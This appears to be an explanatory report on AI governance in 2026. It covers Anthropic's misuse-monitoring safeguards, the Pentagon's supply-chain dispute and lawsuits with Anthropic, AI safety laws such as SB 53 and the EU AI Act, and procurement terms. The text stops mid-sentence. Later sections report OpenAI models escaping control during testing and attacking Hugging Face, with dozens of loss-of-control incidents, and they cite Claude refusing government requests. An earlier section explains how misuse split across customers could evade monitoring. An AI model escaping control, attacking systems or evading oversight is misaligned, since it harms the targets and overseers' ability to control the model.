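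The first customers got Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November, 167 days after the rule took effect. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the release as a public beta. Customers who reach Claude through Microsoft's cloud service were still waiting for it.

Anthropic has not dropped the June rule, despite the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default retention period for six models, versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Mythos and Fable. Anthropic is temporarily offering zero retention, but only for the three Fable models and only for eligible customers' internal business applications. It can change or withdraw the offer at any time, including in response to misuse. Software vendors that build products on Claude may offer zero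 retention to their own business customers only on terms agreed with Anthropic, so a hospital that buys such a product still depends on what its vendor can negotiate.

Letting customers hold the logs counts as zero retention by the usual definition, since the provider stores nothing. Popular AI objected that it is not zero retention, because a copy must still exist somewhere. That copy would be a problem for a law firm that wanted no record at all, perhaps because a court could order the firm to hand it over.

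### A better design or a weaker safeguard?

The answer depends partly on what the new system replaces. The table compares it with the two earlier arrangements and with OpenAI's system.

| | Zero retention before June | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are stored | Nowhere at the provider | With Anthropic or in the cloud service used | In the customer's cloud account | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI |
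| What automated checks cover | One request at a time | Many requests over 30 days | Many requests in a rolling window | Related interactions |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Nobody at the provider | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the developer learns | Results of single-request checks | The flagged conversation | No alert to Anthropic mentioned | Category and severity of the alert |

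The new system is clearly safer than the zero retention in place before June. Banks and hospitals whose requests were previously screened only one at a time now get checks across many requests, and they agreed because the data stays with them. A stricter rule might have protected fewer people if it had driven those customers to a competitor with weaker checks, or to open-weight models whose use no developer monitors.

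The customer may also be better at reviewing some threats. If a thief uses a bank employee's login, the bank can ask the employee about it, cancel the password and look for damage elsewhere in its systems, none of which Anthropic's reviewers could do.

The new system is weaker than the June rule in one respect, though, because a customer that is itself misusing the model receives the alert about its own misuse. Anthropic lowers this risk by limiting access to eligible organisations, but a company that discovers an employee's misuse still has a reason to deal with it quietly. Anthropic's announcement describes alerts going to the customer and does not mention a copy for Anthropic, whereas OpenAI at least learns that a serious alert has occurred. Going by the published descriptions, Anthropic previously kept more information than OpenAI and may now receive less.

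The temporary arrangement is harder to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic had argued that its most capable models needed checks across many requests, but it then let eligible customers use them without having their data stored for at least 83 days before any customer received the replacement. During that time it added a newer model to the arrangement. It could have kept the June rule until the new system was ready, but that would have given customers who could not accept the rule nearly three more months to try OpenAI.

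OpenAI's offer probably didn't produce the new design by itself. Anthropic could hardly have consulted more than 100 companies in the 13 days between the two announcements, so the work must have begun earlier. But the offer may have hurried the announcement and would help explain the temporary return to zero retention. Anthropic had predicted trouble in its risk report if competitors did not follow, and OpenAI publicly declined to.

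Both readings are partly true. The finished design is a reasonable compromise that gives regulated companies more monitoring than they had in May, but the way Anthropic got there looks more like a developer relaxing a safeguard under commercial pressure.

The change was extremely fast compared with the egg pledges. American restaurant and convenience chains took more than six years on average to go cage-free, but farmers had to build new barns, whereas Anthropic could restore an arrangement it had offered until June. The demands also differed, because campaigners pressed food companies to protect hens, while Anthropic's customers wanted to protect their own data. The practice those customers resisted partly protected other people, such as the targets of cyberattacks. Anthropic credits its customers and cloud partners with shaping the new system, and its announcement names no one who spoke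 for those targets.

### Misuse spread across several customers

Anthropic justified the June rule partly by saying that sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts. Under the new design, it matters a great deal whether those accounts belong to one company or several, because each company stores its own data under its own keys.

Suppose a criminal has stolen logins from a bank, a retailer and a hospital. He uses the bank's account to study a flaw in common software, the retailer's to write code that exploits it, and the hospital's to work out how to avoid detection. Each company's records contain only a third of the plan, and its security team might mistake that part for an employee's interest in computer security.

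The published descriptions don't show that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could connect the three. Anthropic says its automated systems can help against attacks that unfold across many sessions and accounts, and Pogorelec describes checks for patterns across requests. Neither says the systems compare one customer's traffic with another's. The systems might do so without exposing any conversations, for instance by sharing a coded summary of a suspicious technique, but customers who insisted on separate storage and keys might object to that too.

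OpenAI's announcement leaves the same gap. It mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts, then describes checks on "related interactions" without specifying whether these can come from different customers. Since OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, it could notice several customers triggering similar alerts in the same week. But if the criminal divides his work well enough, it may not trigger any alerts.

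The June rule may not have solved this problem either. Under it, data from customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud stayed in those providers' environments, so Anthropic did not hold everything in one place. Anthropic could most easily have compared its direct customers, whose data the new design now separates. Pogorelec's example of an attack on about 50 organisations doesn't show how much this matters, because those organisations were the targets, and the attackers may have worked through a single account.

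## The US government as a buyer of AI

The companies that objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule wanted to protect their own data. The US Department of Defense, also a customer, wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department began moving its work to competitors and tried to stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. A powerful buyer can push a developer's standards down as well as up, and the US government has ways to do this that supermarkets don't.

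### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a 59-page ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026, Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

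The department did not seem to object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, it told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general procurement standard by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services.

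Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. If he is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would give Americans little protection from such surveillance.

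Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

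At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. His department followed in early March with formal designations under two laws. The two sides were still negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation that Lin reviewed, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close".

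The department's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the pressure therefore came through its other customers. More than a hundred of them told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A supermarket that drops an egg farm can't apply this kind of pressure, because it can't forbid its other suppliers to buy that farm's eggs.

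### The arguments for and against a supplier's limits

The government mainly argued that a supplier should not restrict lawful military use. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it does not intend sabotage. The institute, which filed a brief for the government, adds that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public.

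Michael said, for example, that during negotiations in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to that. The government also argued that it could not simply inspect Claude for hidden problems. According to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026), its lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would hardware.

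Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei offered to help the department switch suppliers if it wanted to. The company also gave Lin evidence that it could not see the department's prompts, and that it could not change or shut off a model once the department had deployed it. The department and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. The government did not rebut this evidence. Its lawyers shifted from arguing that a model might be shut off during an operation to arguing that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future one.

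The government's case is strongest for not buying Claude itself. No customer has to accept a supplier's conditions, and an army has better reasons than most to want a tool that works every time. Hegseth's announcement also covered defence contractors' use of Claude for work unrelated to the military, and the case for stopping that is much weaker.

Anthropic's argument also has a weakness, because a company's usage policy is a poor substitute for a law on surveillance. The company can change the policy whenever it likes, and voters have no say in it. But Congress had not passed the law Amodei thought necessary, and Anthropic's contract was one of the few places where anyone had written the limit down.

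### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have separate routes of appeal. In San Francisco, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and one of the designations on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with how the department obtains AI during an active conflict. For the time being, Anthropic could work for other agencies but not the Defense Department, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

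On 27 August Lin ruled that all three measures were unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after both Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it, he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

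American courts give the government more room to act on what people say when it is managing its own staff and contracts than when it is regulating the public. Lin ruled that this leniency did not apply, because a permanent government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors went far beyond ending a contract. She left the department "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it never had to keep using Claude.

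In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September by a 2–1 vote. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. The majority saw no retaliation because it thought the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not on the company's opinions about AI regulation.

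Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority thought balancing the competing risks was up to the president and the defence secretary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Whitford (2026) in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

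| | Designation before Lin | Designation before the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law that dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the department may do | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | Bar contracts and subcontracts with a supplier |
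| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

The wording of the laws explains some of the difference. An American company that openly tells its customer what its product won't do is hard to describe as a saboteur working for an adversary. It fits more easily under the 2018 law, which covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use.

The judges also read the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit majority treated past refusals as evidence of risk. In one such episode, in 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave it little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

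Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

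The government appealed Lin's March injunction in California, and both sides then asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal the August ruling too.

### What the Pentagon got

Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* quotes Michael as saying that Anthropic is "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for both the department and the defence industry. The department did not wait for the courts before changing suppliers. Michael said in June that the move was about two thirds complete, with OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini going onto classified networks, according to MeriTalk. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that 90 percent of the department's classified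 AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September. The next day Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the rest would soon follow.

The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to remove the two limits, but in a little over six months it had nearly stopped needing Anthropic for classified work. Its threat to leave was credible because at least two other leading developers were willing to sell to it. By contrast, JPMorgan's security chief complained in 2025 that customers had to rely on a small group of software providers.

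OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. The deal apparently included some safeguards, because Amodei dismissed its "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. He was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, and the memo does not prove that OpenAI gave up the protections Anthropic had insisted on. Still, developers that now negotiate with the department know that Anthropic was banned after it refused to give up those protections.

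The effect also reaches companies that sell to the government. Attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't require contractors to drop Claude if their use of it is unrelated to their Pentagon work, but doing so may be cheaper than proving that the two are separate. CCIA warns of growing uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, so it had reason to stress the uncertainty, but Blank Rome's advice suggests that the uncertainty is real.

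The government's bargaining power had limits, though. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin cites press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were already starting to use it. This interest in Anthropic's newest model makes it hard for the government to convince the company, or a judge, that it considers Anthropic a saboteur.

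### The clause for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies could have ended up with terms much like the Pentagon's. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for other federal agencies, so a clause in its contracts can apply to many of them at once. In March 2026, shortly after the break with Anthropic, GSA circulated a draft clause for AI purchases. The draft gave the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and overrode the vendor's terms where the two conflicted.

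Under that draft, a developer's usage policy would have had little effect once a federal agency was the customer. Anthropic could negotiate with the Pentagon over its two limits, but a standard clause would have settled the question in advance for vendors, including those unaware of the dispute.

GSA's second draft, in June, withdrew much of this and left developers with more control over how customers use their models.

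Companies in the middle of the supply chain still have a problem. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person software firm that builds its product on a large provider's AI model. To sell to the government, the firm has to vouch for a provider whose terms it can't negotiate. Even with the federal government as its customer, it is in the same position as the vendor of the hospital's note-taking tool. The government may lose such vendors and buy from the few companies large enough to deal with developers directly.

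Earlier federal guidance covered more ordinary protections. In memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid becoming dependent on a single vendor. These terms protect the government as a customer, like most private contract terms for AI. That December, in memorandum M-26-04, the office required agencies to buy language models that meet its "unbiased AI principles". The principles cover truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so they do concern how a developer's model behaves, but they have little to do with dangerous capabilities or the security of model weights.

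### Buying to raise standards

California has used its purchasing power in the opposite direction. A 2026 state order asks more of the companies that want to sell AI to the state. Like any purchasing rule, it can only reach vendors that want the customer's business, whereas Proposition 12 reached every shop that sold eggs in California. A developer could decline to sell to the state and go on serving everyone else there. (Laws that bind developers whoever their customers are don't leave them that choice.)

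Whether such an order improves safety depends on how the state checks vendors' claims. Federal cybersecurity rules provide years of evidence on this, and researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, have studied them for lessons about AI, including one on self-certification and one on enforcement.

The Defense Department told contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017. Contractors assessed their own compliance, which worked as poorly as it had under HIPAA. The three-level certification programme that followed only began to appear in new contracts in November 2025, almost eight years after the deadline.

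An AI buyer that asks developers to certify their own safety testing could face a similar delay, and would probably find the answers harder to check. An assessor can confirm whether a contractor requires a second login step, but there is no comparable 110-item list for judging whether a developer has looked hard enough for dangerous capabilities.

Government contracts have one advantage over private ones when a supplier's certificate is false. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the damage, and an employee who reports it can receive a share of the money. In May 2025 the defence company Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought one of its businesses, agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in its contracts. The settlement established no liability, and the sum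 is small for a company of Raytheon's size. But the law gives insiders a reason to report failures that an outside assessor might miss. That would be useful with AI developers, whose staff know far more about their testing than customers do.

The same law would not help if the government never asked for the testing. A developer can't give a false certificate about dangerous-capability tests if its contract doesn't require the tests, and an "any lawful use" clause only requires the developer not to restrict the customer's lawful uses.

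## How fast laws on AI developers have moved

Few customers ask AI developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, but California law has required the largest developers to publish and follow a policy on such testing since 1 January 2026. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union began regulating general-purpose models in August 2025.

### From proposal to binding duty

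| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | January 2025 | March 2025 | April 2021 |
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025 | June 2024 |
| First duty on developers | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines possible from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Proposal to first duty | Just under 12 months | About 22 months | About 51 months |

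California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates its introduction to 7 January 2025 and its enactment to 29 September. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Counting from that first bill, California took more than a year and a half to enact a law.

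SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework, the part of the bill that matters most here, moved much faster. The bill began with whistleblower protection and a public computing project. Senator Scott Wiener added the duty on 9 July 2025, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and it became law 82 days later, about as long as the 84 days Anthropic's customers took to win their change on data retention.

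New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. The version legislators passed would have taken effect 90 days after signing, but an amended version gives developers until January 2027.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, so lawmakers added one during the negotiations. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with that chapter. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

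SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The RAISE Act has similar rules on frameworks and incidents.

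Under the EU Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state.

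### How voluntary frameworks became law

The idea of a safety framework came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rather than from legislators. METR introduced it in 2023, and the first company published a framework that September, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one.

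The frameworks also differed in what they promised. All twelve described safeguards for models in use, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Only nine set thresholds at which a dangerous capability would require stronger protection, and eight said when the company would stop developing a model. A company that published late or ignored its own policy faced bad publicity at most, like a supermarket that missed its cage-free deadline.

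SB 1047 would have gone well beyond these promises. According to Lawfare, it would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom shared its aim but vetoed it, arguing that it would restrict frontier AI too broadly and did not suit the pace of technological change. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report favoured transparency backed by checks on companies' claims. Wiener's July amendments drew on that report.

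SB 53 then lost some of its checks as it moved through the legislature. CSIS reports that a requirement to hire an outside evaluator was added in July but left out of the final text. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the privacy think tank FPF, adds that earlier drafts let the attorney general write rules on the law's key definitions. In the final version, a state department can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

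The duty that survived closely follows what some companies were already doing. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The EU reached a similar result through a code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk for each model, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act in another way.

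The safety framework went from the first voluntary example to a legal duty in California in a little over two years. The first sales bans on eggs from caged hens took effect more than six years after McDonald's cage-free pledge, but egg producers had to build barns, and a developer that already has a framework faces no comparable construction.

### What the laws added and what they left to companies

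The most obvious thing these laws add is a penalty. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than the state fines.

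The laws also require developers to report incidents. New York gives them 72 hours, and California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But developers have to report only incidents that meet the law's definition, and California's is narrow. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if someone is killed or injured. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its law, SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The incident was close to the kind of event that the law's supporters had worried about.

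SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, while the RAISE Act has no such protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The main protection now covers staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. Unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 does not offer whistleblowers a share of any penalty.

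Developers still decide most of what their frameworks contain. SB 53 lists topics a framework must address, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer picks the thresholds. Firms similarly set their own goals under the environmental standard ISO 14001. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said of developers that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

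Johnston's group thinks OpenAI has broken even the rules it chose. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework, which did not cover loss of control. It says it is confident that it complies. If a court found three violations, the fines could not exceed $3 million.

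Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) reports that a watchdog had made a similar accusation in February, which OpenAI also disputed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted that enforcement would work this way in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and so relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. However, Johnston would have had no tiers to look for without the duty to publish.

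Illinois has since gone further. Its law, SB 315, makes outside evaluation compulsory, which California and New York both considered and dropped.

### Enforcement through older laws

The most serious legal action against an AI developer so far relies on laws that are not specific to AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and did not follow its own internal policies.

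According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information and a few dozen redacted messages, but his office still learned of incidents that customers had no way to count.

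The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, although a court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. More importantly, the suit seeks a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices. Bonta has yet to prove his allegations, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

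Bonta filed the suit 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. That was slower than Anthropic's response to its customers but fast for a lawsuit of this size. He did not have to wait for a new statute.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also using powers it already had. On 15 October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for information on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy practices (Cerrudo, 2026, *FTC Demands Answers From OpenAI and Anthropic About AI Safety*). A developer that promises careful testing and doesn't do it may have deceived people, but it is harder to accuse of deception if it never made the promise. Published frameworks therefore give the FTC, as well as California, more statements to check.

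### The federal government

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on how developers test or release their most capable models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release.

The Trump administration has put more effort into limiting what the states do. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and raised the possibility of withholding federal money from states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override many state rules. If Congress passed it, developers might no longer be bound by rules they had only just begun to follow.

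After the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, and reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, the White House considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary. CSIS also lists agreements under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI let a federal centre test models before release. By October, companies were starting to adopt a new self-regulatory safety framework from Trump, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

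Some developers now say they want binding rules. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It made the request only after its own models had attacked another company. On 9 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments. A single national law might be easier for OpenAI to comply with than a different law in every state.

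Kahn (2026) wrote in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that efforts to regulate AI had mostly stalled for years, until warnings from AI company employees made the risk of extinction front-page news. Trump still resisted calls for a slowdown.

### Is legislation too slow for AI?

The EU's experience is the best evidence that laws on AI developers move slowly. The first draft of its AI Act did not cover general-purpose models, which now dominate the field, and more than five years passed between the proposal and the first possible fine for the developer of one. California moved faster, but its definition of a reportable incident was out of date within seven months of taking effect.

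Legislators also face a problem that moving faster would not solve. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, describes it as an evidence dilemma. If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 is partly an attempt to collect that evidence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, likewise favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

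A law can keep up with AI by letting developers revise their own frameworks, but then it requires only what they choose to promise. A law that specified the tests would require more but would become outdated sooner. SB 53 mostly takes the first approach, and one result is the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers.

The main reply to the complaint that laws are slow is that a law in force applies to every developer it covers, including those whose customers ask for nothing. This matters a great deal for dangerous-capability tests, which almost no known private contract requires. Anthropic's customers needed only 84 days, compared with a year's wait for a law, but they were asking for protection of their own data. No comparable group of customers has asked for better tests, so there is no faster private process to compare with the law.

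A law can also cover models that nobody has bought, such as the prerelease ones that attacked Hugging Face. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in July that SB 53 would make companies assess and publish the risks of models they used only internally, which no major developer was doing. Under the final law, developers still have to do the assessments, but they send summaries to the state instead of publishing them.

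SB 53's main duties don't apply to a developer with less than $500 million in revenue, even if its model is highly capable. The developer's customers could still set their own conditions for it.

Governments can also act quickly when they already have the power. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic's data-retention rule took effect for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Few customers could have imposed such a drastic restriction in three days. A directive like this also involves less debate and warning than a statute.

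### What the laws give buyers to write into contracts

Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks companies should not wait for national regulation. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), she advises them to adopt some of the requirements states are enacting, such as independent assessment, when they buy from suppliers. The buyer then doesn't have to invent its own standard, and the developer may already be doing the work for a regulator.

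SB 53 could help the hospital that buys a note-taking tool from a small vendor, because it already requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The hospital could require the vendor to use only models from developers with such a framework, and to tell the hospital about any changes to it. The vendor can find the framework and any changes on the developer's website.

Documentation is another example, since vendors often know little about the models they build on. The EU Act requires developers to give companies that build on their models information about what the models can and can't do, and the code of practice includes a standard form for this information. A hospital in Europe can therefore ask its vendor for a document that the vendor has a legal right to receive. The form mainly covers the model's design, training and use, so the hospital won't learn much from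 it about dangerous-capability tests.

Incident reports are currently less useful to buyers, because developers send them to the government and California will publish only anonymised summaries. A customer that deals directly with a developer could ask for a copy of any report about a model it uses, with sensitive details removed. This would take little extra work, since the developer has to write the report anyway. The customer could also set a lower reporting threshold than SB 53's, so that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would count even if nobody was hurt.

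A contract can make the law easier to enforce. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a customer who thinks a developer has ignored its framework can do little except complain. If the contract makes following the framework a condition of sale, the customer can cancel or sue without waiting for the state. The contract should specify which version of the framework applies, because SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

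## What a buyer can check in a hen house and in an AI system

A customer can make a developer's safety framework a condition of sale, but then has to check whether the developer followed it. Food companies could check much more easily whether eggs were cage-free, so the two markets may not be comparable in this respect.

### How inspectors check that eggs are cage-free

Most of the checking happens at the farm. California's Proposition 12, for example, requires that hens be free to roam the barn and have perches, nest boxes, and areas for scratching and dust bathing. Each hen needs at least 1 square foot of usable floor space in a multi-tiered barn, or 1.5 square feet in a single-level barn. Workers must be able to stand among the hens while looking after them, which is impossible in a battery cage. An inspector can confirm nearly all of this by walking through the barn, and can calculate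 the space per hen from the floor plan and the number of birds.

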